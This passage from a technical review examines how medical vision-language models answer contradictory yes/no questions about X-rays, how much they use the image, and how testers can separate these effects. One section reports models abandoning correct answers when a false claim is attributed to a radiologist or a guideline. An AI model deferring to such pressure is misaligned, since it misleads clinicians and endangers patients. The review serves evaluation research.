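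The table gives the results for the seven English tasks, as percentages of 3,394 answers to each version. "Accepts" means choosing the first option, such as "Valid", and "rejects" means choosing the second.

| Model | Rejects, neutral question | "No" to the plain yes/no question | Accepts, neutral question | "No" to "Do you disagree?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14% | 41% | 86% | 41% |
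| Mistral-Small-24B | 20% | 62% | 80% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 12% | 29% | 88% | 47% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 48% | 63% | 52% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 63% | 63% | 43% |

All five models rejected the first option more often when the question asked for a "yes" or "no". Llama-3.1-8B, for example, chose the second option 14% of the time but answered "no" 41% of the time. This is the opposite of the expected bias. Braun concludes that the models lean toward the word "no", whether it means agreement or disagreement.

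The last two columns support a different conclusion. Answering no to "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" means accepting that it is valid, so a consistent model would answer no as often as it chose "Valid" in the neutral version. All five models did so less often. Llama-3.3-70B answered no only 8% of the time, but chose "Valid" 52% of the time in the neutral version. Braun compared the no answers with the neutral answers that *rejected* the first option, which is the wrong baseline. Compared with the right baseline, the models seem to lean toward rejecting the statement in the question, even when that means answering yes.

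Either tendency would make a model answer no to both "Is this image normal?" and "Is this image abnormal?" But the study used only legal texts and no images, and its German and Polish results showed no consistent pattern. It gives good reason not to assume that the bias must be toward yes, but it is weak evidence about how a medical model will answer.

### Giving up a correct answer when a radiologist disagrees

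Models can also agree with the person asking. Aranya and Desai (2026), in *To Agree or To Be Right?*, tested six small VLMs on 1,151 questions from VQA-RAD, SLAKE and PathVQA, which covers pathology images. Whenever a model answered correctly, they repeated the question with a false claim attributed to a senior radiologist, a panel of five radiologists or a medical guideline.

The table shows how often each model kept its correct answer on the VQA-RAD questions.

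| Model | Senior radiologist | Panel of five | Guideline |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDEFICS2 | 21.5% | 32.6% | 36.8% |
| LLaVA-Med | 22.4% | 4.2% | 15.1% |
| MedVLM-R1 | 3.8% | 8.0% | 3.1% |
| MedGemma | 0.2% | 8.0% | 0.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.4% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Qwen3-VL never kept a correct answer on this dataset or the other two, although it had given its original answers an average probability of 91%. A rate of exactly zero is suspicious, and it would be useful to see the replies, because the scoring might have exaggerated the effect by counting any change of wording as a change of answer. It would also help to know how often the models changed their answers when asked to reconsider without any claim, or when the claim was correct.

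Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025) found the same weakness in a larger study, *Benchmarking and Mitigate Sycophancy in Medical Vision-Language Models*, which applied seven kinds of pressure to models answering 5,000 questions. Each model abandoned, on average, between 27% and 80% of its correct answers. Yes/no questions and questions about location were the most vulnerable. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which models had changed their answers in earlier tests, so the rates for ordinary questions are probably lower.

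Yielding to a claim is different from agreeing with a question, and it may hide contradictions. Suppose a tester begins both questions of a pair with "A senior radiologist thinks this image is normal." A model that always agrees with the radiologist will answer no to "Is this image abnormal?" and yes to "Is this image normal?" These answers are consistent, even if the patient has pneumonia. Agreement would produce identical answers only if the model treated each question as a claim, so that "Is this image abnormal?" suggested disease and "Is this image normal?" suggested health. None of these experiments shows that a plain question has this effect.

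### Questions with a false premise

Asking "Where is the fracture?" comes closer to testing whether the question can mislead a model. If the X-ray is normal, every location is wrong, and the correct answer is that there is no fracture.

*MedVH* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) included 500 questions of this type about chest X-rays. Each asked about a feature that the film didn't show, and one of the options was "The question contains a clinically incorrect premise." GPT-4V picked this option 35.6% of the time and CheXagent 18.2%. The other five models picked it less than 5% of the time, including LLaVA-Med at 0.4%. All of these models date from before 2025, so the figures don't show how current models perform.

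The models may have failed for reasons other than accepting the premise. GPT-4V got only 18.6% of comparable questions right when the premise was true, so it had little ability to answer them at all. When the researchers shortened the option to "None of the above", LLaVA picked it much more often and GPT-4V picked it less often, although GPT-4V still rejected the other options. LLaVA appears to have ignored the longer statement, regardless of how it interpreted the question.

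The benchmark also has plain yes/no questions about abnormalities that the film doesn't show. The published scores imply that GPT-4V wrongly said yes to 68% of them, LLaVA-Med to 83% and LLaVA to 96%. These models leaned toward yes, unlike the models in Braun's text-only study. The difference could come from the questions themselves or from how older VLMs were trained, which Wadhawan and colleagues blame for the tendency to say yes.

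The same models agreed much less often in another part of the benchmark, where Gu and colleagues gave them a suggested answer and asked them to explain whether it was correct.

| Model | Disagreed with a wrong answer | Disagreed with a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 74.6% | 53.4% |
| LLaVA | 56.2% | 50.4% |
| LLaVA-Med | 30.8% | 54.0% |
| CheXagent | 96.4% | 76.8% |
| MiniGPT | 93.8% | 95.0% |

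CheXagent and MiniGPT rejected nearly every suggestion, right or wrong, and LLaVA-Med rejected right answers more often than wrong ones. If these models had a general tendency to agree, they would have accepted most of the suggestions. A model that says yes to "Is there a fracture?" may well reject a suggestion that there is one, so it seems better to describe which way a model leans in a particular format than to call it agreeable.

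### Observations that would separate the explanations

Testers can distinguish misread negation from a bias toward yes or no by asking two plain questions about each image, "Is this image abnormal?" and "Is this image normal?", and a third with an explicit negation, such as "Is it true that this image is not abnormal?" The negated wording is clumsy, but it is clearer than "Isn't this image abnormal?", where a bare yes or no can be ambiguous.

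The table shows the answers expected from a model that can tell the films apart but has one strong tendency. In each cell, the first answer is to "Is this image abnormal?"

| Tendency | Film | With "normal?" | With "not abnormal?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlooks "not" | Abnormal | Yes, no | Yes, yes |
| Overlooks "not" | Normal | No, yes | No, no |
| Leans toward yes | Either | Yes, yes | Yes, yes |
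| Leans toward no | Either | No, no | No, no |

Negation is the likely cause if a model contradicts itself only when the question contains "not", but there must be another cause if it does so just as often with "normal" and "abnormal". For questions about a particular finding, testers can use affirmative phrases like those Abbasi and colleagues collected. "Is the heart enlarged?" and "Is the heart of normal size?" avoid negation, although the correct answer to both is no if the heart is unusually small.

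A model might also confuse "normal" with "abnormal" themselves, as in the earlier example of a model that recognizes pneumonia perfectly. To detect this, testers should count the pairs with two yeses and the pairs with two noes separately for abnormal and normal films. Here are invented results for two models, each tested on 50 films of each kind:

| Model | Abnormal: two yeses | Abnormal: two noes | Normal: two yeses | Normal: two noes |
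|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 2 | 3 | 28 |
| B | 30 | 2 | 29 | 2 |

Each model gave the same answer to both questions in 63 of 100 pairs. Model A's repeated answer changed with the kind of film, which suggests that it recognized the disease but confused the questions. Model B mostly answered yes to both questions for either kind of film.

In the results McLaughlin and colleagues published for LLaVA, the model's one-word answer to "Is this image normal?" was no for 25 of the 50 chest X-rays with pneumonia and 20 of the 50 healthy ones. Its answer to "Is this image abnormal?" was yes for two X-rays in each group. It must therefore have answered no to both questions for 23 to 25 of the X-rays with pneumonia and 18 to 20 of the healthy ones. If LLaVA had recognized the pneumonia but confused the two words, it should have answered no to both questions only for healthy X-rays. A tendency to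 answer no fits the results much better, provided that GPT-5.1 read the one-word replies correctly.

The next step is to remove "yes" and "no" by asking, "Is this image normal or abnormal?" If a model contradicts itself on the yes/no pair but classifies the films correctly here, the yes/no format probably masked its ability to tell them apart. If it answers "abnormal" for every film, the model may lack the visual information or default to that diagnosis.

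Testers should ask this question twice, once with the options in each order. In the *CXR-ContraBench* questions about absent findings, swapping the options reduced how often MedGemma-4B picked the negated one from 351 to 256 out of 507.

A model that favors the word "no" and a model that tends to reject statements would both answer "no" to both questions in the plain pair. Asking "Do you disagree that this image is normal?" distinguishes them, as it did for Braun's models, because the first would answer "no" and the second "yes." The double negative may confuse some models, so testers should first check that a model can answer this type of question about something obvious, such as whether the picture is an X-ray.

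## How can one tell whether the image affected the answer?

The most direct test is to ask the same question again with a different image, or with none, and compare the answers. If a model answers yes to "Is this image abnormal?" for an X-ray showing pneumonia and no for a healthy one, something in the X-rays changed its answer. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because yes/no answers often match by chance and the correct answer may be the same for both images.

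### Four ways to change the image

Each of these controls keeps the question, the model and its settings the same.

| Control | What the model receives | What else stays the same | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only | The question alone | Nothing | The model may refuse, or fall back on a guess |
| Blank image | A plain gray or black picture | There is still an image | The picture is unlike anything the model normally receives |
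| Image swap | Another patient's image | It is still a real medical image | Both images may deserve the same answer |
| Region mask | The same image with a rectangle over the finding | The patient and the rest of the image | Signs of the disease may remain outside the rectangle |

A tester who knows the diagnoses can choose whether swapping the image should change the correct answer. Masking tests need a comparison with a black rectangle of the same size elsewhere on the film, to show how often such a rectangle changes the answer regardless of what it covers.

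All four controls compare only the model's outputs, not its internal computations. *Mirage Probes* (2026) calls the comparison of answers with and without the image a behavioral proxy, because a single reply can't show whether the model used the image.

### Confident answers without the image

In *Rethinking Closed-Ended Medical VLM Evaluation*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked seven VLMs yes/no questions from three datasets, VQA-RAD, SLAKE and VQA-Med-2019. They then repeated the questions with no image, with a black image and with a random image from the same dataset. The table gives averages over the 21 combinations of model and dataset. Confidence is the probability of whichever answer the model favors, so it can't fall below 0.5.

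| Input | Accuracy | Confidence | Share of yes answers | Same answer as with the real image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real image | 76.2% | 0.871 | 48.7% | – |
| No image | 54.4% | 0.790 | 49.6% | 60.4% |
| Black image | 54.0% | 0.794 | 30.4% | 57.3% |
| Random image | 56.0% | 0.901 | 29.4% | 61.9% |

Without the image, accuracy fell almost to chance, so the images must have mattered for many answers. But the models remained nearly as confident as before. Wu and colleagues are most concerned about "stable wrongness", meaning wrong answers that stay confident and repeatable even when the image is missing or belongs to someone else. A common safeguard, asking a question several times and distrusting answers that vary, can't catch an error that the model repeats every time.

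The 60.4% figure is less striking than it looks, because it includes both right and wrong answers, and two unrelated sets of answers with these yes rates would match about 50% of the time.

The high confidence with random images may also be partly justified. VQA-RAD and SLAKE both include images of heads, chests and abdomens, so swapping images can produce questions such as "Is the liver enlarged?" about a brain scan. A confident "no" is a reasonable reply, and such replies would also help explain why the share of "yes" answers fell.

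### Counterfactual Answer Sensitivity

Wu and colleagues use the same idea to estimate how likely an individual answer is to be wrong. Their score, Counterfactual Answer Sensitivity (CAS), works as follows:

1. Ask the question with the real image, and record the answer and the probabilities of yes and no.
2. Ask it again with no image, a black image, a noisy image and a blurred image.
3. For each altered input, calculate four numbers: the change in the log probability of the original answer, the change in its margin over the opposite answer, the probability it still has, and whether it is still the favored answer (1 or 0).
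4. Reduce these to nine numbers. They are the mean, highest and lowest value of each of the two changes, the mean and highest remaining probability, and the share of altered inputs that left the answer the same.
5. Feed the nine numbers into a logistic regression, trained on questions with known answers, which returns the risk that the original answer is wrong.

The image can affect the margin, which is the log probability of yes minus that of no, without changing the answer. Suppose a model gives yes a probability of 90% for two questions, each about a different X-ray. When a black image replaces the X-ray, the probability falls to 60% for the first question and 88% for the second. The model still answers yes to both, but the margin falls from 2.2 to 0.4 for the first question and only from 2.2 to 2.0 for the second, so the first answer depended much more on the X-ray.

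The researchers measured error detection with the AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5. The last column shows the share of answers a clinic could accept if it wanted at most 10% of the accepted answers to be wrong.

| Method | AUROC | Answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
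| Agreement between repeated samples | 0.555 | 14.2% |
| Hallucination-aware calibration (HAC), strongest version | 0.575 | 17.9% |
| PTrue, a confidence score | 0.616 | 31.2% |
| CAS | 0.736 | 49.6% |

HAC combines repeated sampling with other warning signs. Its average rose to 0.586 when Wu and colleagues picked its best version separately for each model and dataset. Their headline gain of 0.150 for CAS is over this HAC average, and the gain over PTrue is smaller, at 0.120. CAS beat HAC in all 21 combinations of model and dataset, but the margin of error for the difference included zero in seven of them, among them all three tests of MedGemma-4B.

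Whether the answer changed barely helped to detect errors, with an AUROC of 0.538 on its own, while the change in margin alone scored 0.711. In the fifth of answers that CAS rated riskiest, the model kept its answer on 51% of the altered inputs, compared with 61% in the safest fifth. The answers most likely to be wrong were therefore not the most stable, which suggests that wrong answers that stay the same when the input changes are only part of the problem.

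CAS may also work partly because it reflects the model's ordinary confidence in its answer. Its calculation includes the margin with the real image, and a large margin can drop further when the image is altered. Comparing CAS with the real-image margin alone would show how much the altered images contribute.

### Consistent wording, unused image

A model that ignores the image can still answer every rewording of a question the same way. *PSF-Med* found paraphrase flip rates (how often rewording a question changed the answer) from 3% to 37% across models. The researchers then tested three of the models on 2,499 chest X-ray questions about whether a finding was present. They replaced each X-ray with a plain gray image in one test and with another patient's X-ray in a second test.

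| Model | Paraphrase flip rate | Same answer with a gray image | Different answer after a swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B | 9.4% | 85.0% | 19.6% |
| MedGemma-4B | 18.2% | 66.4% | 30.8% |
| CheXagent | 28.1% | 71.2% | 26.4% |

MedGemma-27B was the most consistent model and the least affected by losing the image. *PSF-Med* interprets this as a tension between consistency and use of the image. But three models are too few to establish a trend, and CheXagent doesn't fit the pattern well, since it flipped most often yet kept more of its answers without the image than MedGemma-4B did. In the paper's main results for X-rays from the same hospital, the smaller MedGemma model was also more consistent than the larger one, with a flip rate of 6.7% compared with 10.6%.

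saillab (2026), the University of New Haven group behind the benchmark, also keeps a public leaderboard. It counts the share of paraphrases that change the answer, not the share of questions with at least one change. This gives lower figures. If each of four paraphrases has an independent 5% chance of changing the answer, the first rate is 5% and the second is about 19%.

The leaderboard's newest results, from August 2026, come from US (MIMIC-CXR), Spanish (PadChest) and Vietnamese (VinDr-CXR) chest X-rays:

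| Model | Flip rate, all three datasets | Flip rate, VinDr-CXR |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 5.7% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 5.9% | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, thinking off | 8.4% | 10.6% |
| Claude Opus 5, adaptive thinking | 9.5% | 13.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.7% | 17.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.1% | 16.2% |

These runs used only the 500 hardest questions in each dataset. According to the leaderboard, their results should not be compared with those for the full benchmark, on which MedGemma-27B averages 9.5%.

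A model that always answers yes never flips, so the leaderboard excludes a model's result on a dataset from its average if the model answered yes to more than 98% of that dataset's original questions. For example, it excludes LLaVA-Rad's flip rate of 0.8% on PadChest.

There is no matching rule for models that nearly always answer no, though the Vietnamese results show that one would help. The recorded answer to all 500 Vietnamese questions is yes, but GPT-5-mini answered yes to only 4.2% of them, according to the data that saillab (2026) published alongside the leaderboard. Its flip rate on these questions was low mostly because it kept giving the same wrong answer. GPT-5.6 Sol flipped more than three times as often but answered 35.8% of the questions correctly.

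### How often would the answers match by chance?

If a model answers yes to a share *p* of questions with the real image and a share *q* with the altered one, unrelated answers would match with probability:

*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

When Kimi K3 was shown another patient's X-ray, 85.0% of its answers to the Vietnamese questions stayed the same. This is little evidence that it ignored the X-rays, because it answered "no" more than 90% of the time in both conditions, so 84.7% of the answers would have matched by chance. MedGemma-27B kept 85.0% of its answers when shown a gray image, but this figure is equally hard to interpret without its yes rates.

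Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement. It is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by the largest value that difference could take. A kappa of 0 means that the answers match no more often than expected by chance, and 1 means that they always match. Kimi K3's kappa on these questions is 0.02.

The table shows results for the 500 hardest questions from the US dataset.

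| Model | Same answer after a swap (chance) | Kappa | Same answer with no image (chance) | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 58.4% (51.3%) | 0.14 | 59.0% (51.6%) | 0.15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.0% (57.2%) | 0.25 | 37.8% (35.4%) | 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 5, adaptive thinking | 72.0% (55.2%) | 0.37 | 72.4% (58.6%) | 0.33 |
| Kimi K3 | 60.7% (50.0%) | 0.21 | 52.3% (50.3%) | 0.04 |

Some answers would have changed even with the same X-ray. When saillab repeated the test of GPT-5-mini without altering anything, 7.5% of its answers changed, compared with 41.6% after a swap. Randomness therefore can't explain most of the changes after a swap. The other models had no repeat run.

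Accuracy alone can fail to show whether an image affected a model's answers. On the 478 difficult questions that Claude Opus 5 answered even without an X-ray, its accuracy was 62.8% both with and without one, although removing the X-rays made 66 right answers wrong and 66 wrong answers right. Giving the model another patient's X-ray lowered its accuracy from 63.8% to 56.2%.

### Swapping in the opposite diagnosis

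When a random X-ray replaces the original, the correct answer may or may not change. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* tests these two cases separately. For each question that a model answered correctly, such as "Is pneumonia present in this chest X-ray?", the researchers replaced the original X-ray with one that had the same label for that finding and, separately, with one that had the opposite label. The table shows how many of the correct answers changed.

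| Model | Changed, same label | Changed, opposite label | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO (image only) | 17.7% | 59.5% | 41.8 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 22.3% | 53.6% | 30.9 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 23.9% | 53.5% | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.7% | 48.4% | 22.7 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 13.6% | 15.0% | 1.4 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0 |

(Gemma's difference isn't exactly the gap between its two percentages, because it covers only the questions it answered after both swaps.)

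The difference between the two percentages matters more than either one alone. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed some answers after a swap, but about as often when the diagnosis stayed the same as when it was reversed, so the image affected its answers without making them follow the diagnosis. LLaVA-Med-7B answered yes to every question. The first four systems responded only partly to the diagnosis, since they kept about half of their correct answers when the new X-ray made those answers wrong.

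These four systems may have responded to more than the disease. X-rays with and without a finding can also differ in the direction of the X-ray beam, the patient's other illnesses and the tubes or devices in view. When both replacements had the same view as the original, the differences for these systems ranged from 16.1 to 33.5 points instead of 22.7 to 41.8. Every system showed the same general behavior on a second dataset, CheXpert.

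The first version of *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, from June 2026, covered nine systems and described only same-label swaps. It reported that a text-only model's accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from a radiologist's. But in the revised version, which covers eight systems, two radiologists read 200 X-rays, half with the finding in question and half without, and scored 86.0% and 82.0%. The systems scored between 50.0% and 73.0%.

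The revision also includes 80 difficult X-rays, all with the finding present. On these, a text-only model scored 83.8%, the majority vote of three radiologists scored 76.3%, and LLaVA-Med-7B scored 100% by always answering yes. The comparison therefore also needs X-rays without the finding.

### When an unchanged answer still depends on the image

If an X-ray showing pneumonia is swapped for another patient's X-ray that also shows it, a model that reads both correctly will give the same answer twice. In saillab's test on the Spanish dataset, GPT-5.6 Sol kept 77.0% of its answers after a swap. But in 242 of the 500 swaps, the correct answer was known to be the same for both X-rays. Excluding those swaps, the model kept 57.8% of its answers.

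Masking avoids this problem because the patient stays the same, but it doesn't always remove all the evidence. The audit used 452 boxes that radiologists had drawn around findings on chest X-rays. The researchers covered one box at a time (some X-rays had several), then covered an area of the same size elsewhere, usually the mirror-image position on the other side of the chest.

| Model | Correct answers changed, finding covered | Correct answers changed, other area covered |
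|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 33.5% | 15.3% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 29.8% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 17.5% | 13.5% |
| RAD-DINO (image only) | 6.3% | 2.8% |

Covering the finding had more effect than covering another area, so the marked region mattered. But RAD-DINO, which receives only the X-ray and not the question, kept nearly 94% of its correct answers with the finding covered, even though it had responded most strongly to the diagnosis in the swap test.

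The radiologists' results show the same problem. One changed 38.4% of correct answers when the finding was covered, and the other changed only 13.3%. The lower rate doesn't mean that the second radiologist ignored the X-rays, because some of the evidence can lie outside a box. When two radiologists rated 120 of the boxes, one judged that only 58 covered the finding's main location, and the other only 47. For fluid in the lungs, each accepted at most one box out of 15.

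### A top score without images

Text-only controls are most useful for testing whether the questions can be answered without the image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on ReXVQA, a set of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays, with the images removed. On test questions it had not seen in training, the model scored higher than every multimodal model they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It must have learned patterns in the wording of the questions and options.

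A model can therefore score high on ReXVQA without an image. The multimodal models may not have used the same patterns, though, since not all of them had trained on these questions in this way.

Asadi and colleagues also tested four leading models of late 2025 on six benchmarks with and without images. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy without them. Some of that accuracy comes from guessing. If a model's accuracy on yes/no questions falls from 75% to 50%, it has lost everything the image contributed but still kept 67% of its accuracy. This matters most for one of the six benchmarks, a set of 430 yes/no questions from VQA-RAD. Comparing the accuracy without images to the score for guessing is more informative than the percentage kept.

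### Missing and blank images are unusual input

Models may treat a missing image as a special case. In the chest X-ray audit, the researchers replaced every X-ray with random noise or a photograph of a cat. Gemma-4-26B responded to most questions about the cat photograph with "I cannot answer this question because there is no chest". Whenever Gemma-4-26B, Qwen3-VL-32B or MedGemma-1.5-4B did give an answer, it was no. Between 25.1% and 41.3% of their correct answers therefore stayed the same, because those answers had already been no with the real X-ray.

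The default answer also differs between models. On the Vietnamese questions, removing the X-ray raised Claude Opus 5's share of yes answers from 32.8% to 73.6% (with adaptive thinking) and lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's from 35.8% to 0.4%. Much of that change reflects how the models respond to a missing image, so it is weak evidence of how they read an X-ray when they have one.

The instructions also affect accuracy when the image is missing. Asadi and colleagues removed images without telling GPT-5.1, then repeated the test with a prompt that told the model that the image was missing and asked it to guess. Its accuracy was lower with the second prompt on all three benchmarks they compared. Without such a warning, models confidently described nonexistent images more than 60% of the time on average, across 200 questions on 20 subjects.

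A tester should report which prompt the text-only control used. Removing the image without comment is closer to a failed upload in a clinic, while asking the model to guess measures what it can deduce from the question. Neither is a good substitute for swapping in a real X-ray with the opposite diagnosis.

### Running the controls on both questions

None of these studies asked both questions of a contradictory pair under each image condition. To do so, a tester can take an abnormal X-ray and ask "Is this image abnormal?" and "Is this image normal?" with each of the following:

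1. The original X-ray.
2. The original X-ray again, to measure random variation.
3. Another abnormal X-ray.
4. A normal X-ray.
5. No image.
6. A blank image.

This takes twelve separate conversations per X-ray, or 1,200 for a test with 100 X-rays. Both questions must use the same replacement image, or the two answers will describe different patients. The test should also start from normal X-rays, with steps 3 and 4 reversed. Steps 1 and 4 together make up the crossed test.

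The repeated pairs help explain contradictions. Suppose a model answers yes to both questions about 60 of 100 abnormal X-rays. The table shows how many of these 60 pairs still get two yeses when repeated, using invented results for two such models.

| Second input | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| The same X-ray | 57 | 57 |
| Another abnormal X-ray | 55 | 50 |
| A normal X-ray | 54 | 8 |

Model A's contradictions have little to do with the X-ray, but Model B's clearly depend on it. Model B's answers about the normal X-rays can show why. If it mostly answers no to both questions, it has probably confused "normal" with "abnormal". If it mostly answers both correctly, it can tell the questions apart but tends to answer yes when the X-ray is abnormal.

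Two yes/no answers have four possible combinations, so chance agreement is calculated slightly differently for pairs. If the share of each combination is the same before and after the change, the tester squares each share and adds the results. For example, if a model answers yes-yes in 80% of pairs, yes-no in 10%, no-yes in 5% and no-no in 5%, about 66% of pairs would match by chance. If the shares change, the tester multiplies each combination's old share by its new one and adds the products.

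Asking both questions also helps with the problem of blank images. If a black picture simply makes a model more likely to answer no, it should lower the margins for both questions. That reduces the lean toward yes (half their sum), but not necessarily the lean toward "abnormal" (half their difference). Here is an invented example in which two models start with the same margins:

| Input | Margin for "abnormal?" | Margin for "normal?" | Lean toward yes | Lean toward "abnormal" |
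|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray with pneumonia, either model | +3 | +1 | 2 | 1 |
| Black image, model C | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Black image, model D | −0.5 | −2.5 | −1.5 | 1 |

Both models switch from two yeses to two noes. A tester who asked only one question might conclude that both had used the X-ray to judge the patient. But model D leans toward "abnormal" just as much when the picture is black, so that lean probably didn't come from the X-ray. Model C's lean disappears with the black picture. A black picture might itself suggest a diagnosis, so model C is also worth testing with a normal X-ray, which should move its lean toward "normal".

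Masks work better with questions about one finding, such as "Is a pleural effusion visible?" and "Is the image free of any visible pleural effusion?", than with general questions about whether the image is normal. If the patient also has an enlarged heart, covering the effusion doesn't make the whole image normal, so the correct answers to the general questions might not change.

Using the text-only control to filter out individual questions would ruin the test. Asadi and colleagues suggest cleaning a benchmark by deleting every question that any of the models under comparison answers correctly without the image. If one of those models always answers yes, it gets exactly one question right in every contradictory pair, so this rule would delete that question and leave no complete pairs. Testers who want to remove questions that are too easy to guess should keep or delete whole pairs.

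## Can models be made coherent without losing sight of the image?

Training can make a model's answers more consistent with each other, but it may do so by making the model rely less on the image. In one experiment, fine-tuning a medical model nearly eliminated contradictions between its answers to rewordings of the same question, but the number of answers that changed when the image was removed also fell by more than half. A narrower change to the same model avoided this problem but reduced contradictions less.

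### A penalty for answers that don't fit together

*Consistency-preserving Visual Question Answering in Medical Imaging* added a penalty to ordinary training that links its main question, about the grade of macular edema, to its sub-questions about the deposits in the same eye. For each question, let *H* be minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. *H* is close to zero when the model is confident and right. In the version with the best overall accuracy, the penalty for a linked pair is:

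*H*(sub-question) × max(0, 1 − *H*(main question))

Suppose the model gives the correct grade a probability of 90% and the correct answer to a sub-question only 20%. The values of *H* are 0.11 and 1.61, so the penalty is about 1.44. If the correct grade had a probability of only 30%, its *H* would be above 1, so there would be no penalty. The method therefore targets models that grade correctly but get the supporting evidence wrong.

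Averaged over ten training runs, accuracy rose from 81.46% to 83.49%. When the model answered a main question correctly, the share of its sub-questions that the model also got right rose from 89.21% to 94.20%. Accuracy on the grade rose slightly, from 80.23% to 80.69%, even though a model could also reduce the penalty by becoming less sure of the correct grade.

The researchers didn't repeat the test without images, but they did ask one sub-question, "Are there hard exudates in this region?", with different parts of the eye visible and the rest blacked out. A model that ignored the image would give the same answer every time. The trained model got 83.16% of these questions right, which is hard to explain by the wording alone unless one answer was much more common than the other.

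### Training on reworded questions

In *Knowing or Guessing?*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used reworded questions instead of linked ones. Their dataset, RoMed, has 144,000 questions based on VQA-RAD, SLAKE and PathVQA. GPT-4o wrote variations that changed single words, whole sentences or the way a question expressed its meaning, and then checked them itself.

The training method has two parts. The first teaches the model the correct answer to the original question and to three rewordings. The second, called contrastive learning, works on the model's internal representation of the image and question together. It pulls the representations of a question and its rewordings closer, and pushes those of unrelated questions away. For each rewording, the loss is:

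−log [ exp(*s*⁺/τ) / (exp(*s*⁺/τ) + Σ exp(*s*⁻/τ)) ]

Here *s*⁺ is the similarity between the original and the rewording, each *s*⁻ is the similarity between the original and an unrelated question, and τ controls how much differences in similarity matter.

The table shows the accuracy of one version of LLaVA-Med on RoMed's closed questions.

| Training | VQA-RAD questions | SLAKE questions | PathVQA questions |
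|---|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 63.9% | 71.9% | 64.1% |
| Correct answers to rewordings only | 65.0% | 73.5% | 64.9% |
| Contrastive learning only | 74.6% | 74.6% | 70.0% |
| Both | 81.4% | 82.7% | 82.8% |

Teaching the model more wordings did little on its own, but it helped considerably in combination with contrastive learning.

The gain in consistency is harder to judge. Jiang and colleagues claim an improvement of 50%, but their two measures of inconsistency fell by only about 9% to 30%. One is the standard deviation of the answers divided by their mean, which can fall just because more answers are right. The other is the mean absolute deviation, which can't exceed 0.5 if right answers count as 1 and wrong ones as 0. Several reported values are above 50, so the scale is unclear.

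Jiang and colleagues didn't test their models without images either. Their rewordings also keep the same meaning, so the training doesn't directly teach a model to give opposite answers to "normal" and "abnormal".

### "Consistent but Dangerous"

In *Consistent but Dangerous*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) tested what happens without the image. They fine-tuned MedGemma-4B to give similar probabilities of yes and no to a question and its rewordings. This objective compares the model's answers only with each other, so a model that always answers yes satisfies it perfectly.

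They then sorted the answers to 98 chest X-ray questions from MIMIC-CXR into four classes. An answer is consistent if the model gives it to the original question and all five rewordings. It is "image-reliant" if it changes when the image is removed. The last three columns show the number of answers in each class. One version of the fine-tuning adjusted only layers 15 to 19 of the model, and the other adjusted all 34 layers.

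| Class | Consistent? | Changes without the image? | Original model | Five layers tuned | All layers tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | Yes | Yes | 31 | 21 | 17 |
| Fragile | No | Yes | 13 | 13 | 2 |
| Dangerous | Yes | No | 25 | 57 | 77 |
| Worst | No | No | 29 | 7 | 2 |

Tuning all the layers cut the paraphrase flip rate from 42.9% to 4.1%, but the share of "Dangerous" answers rose from 25.5% to 78.6%. Even with only 98 questions, chance can't plausibly explain changes this large.

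The definition of consistency is strict, because one different answer among the five rewordings is enough to make a question inconsistent.

The rise in "Dangerous" answers also overstates the loss of image use. That class grew by 52, but "Worst" shrank by 27, and "Worst" answers already stayed the same when the image was removed, so making them consistent did no further damage to image use. The number of answers that changed without the image is a clearer measure of the damage, and it fell from 44 to 19.

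A model that read every X-ray correctly but always answered no without an image would still have many "Dangerous" answers. The correct answer is no for about half of the 98 questions, so about half of its answers would stay the same when the image was removed. It is therefore fairest to compare the total share of unchanged answers, which rose from 55% to 81%, with that 50%.

The same problem makes the study's second dataset, PadChest, almost unusable for this purpose. When removing the image changes a yes/no answer, exactly one of the two answers is right, so the published figures let us calculate a model's accuracy without images. For the original MedGemma, it was about 98%, compared with 42.3% with images. Always answering yes would have scored only 81%, so the model must have been able to infer most of the recorded answers from the wording of the questions. Only about 5 of its 80 "Ideal"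 answers on PadChest were right.

Sadanandan and Behzadan also report a strong negative correlation (−0.89) between the flip rate and the share of "Dangerous" answers, across ten combinations of model and dataset. Part of this correlation follows from the definitions, because an answer must be consistent to count as "Dangerous". A model with a flip rate of 80% therefore can't have more than 20% of its answers in that class.

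Fine-tuning for consistency doesn't always reduce image use. The same training gave another model, LLaVA-Rad, fewer flipped answers on 78 MIMIC-CXR questions, down from 24 to 17. The number of answers that changed when the image was removed rose from 16 to 25. It's unclear why the two models responded differently.

Sadanandan and Behzadan suggest rewarding consistency only when the answer differs from the one the model gives without an image. They haven't tested this, and it could backfire. If the model answers no without an image, it would get no reward for correctly and consistently answering no about a healthy patient's X-ray.

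### Would training on contradictory pairs escape the trap?

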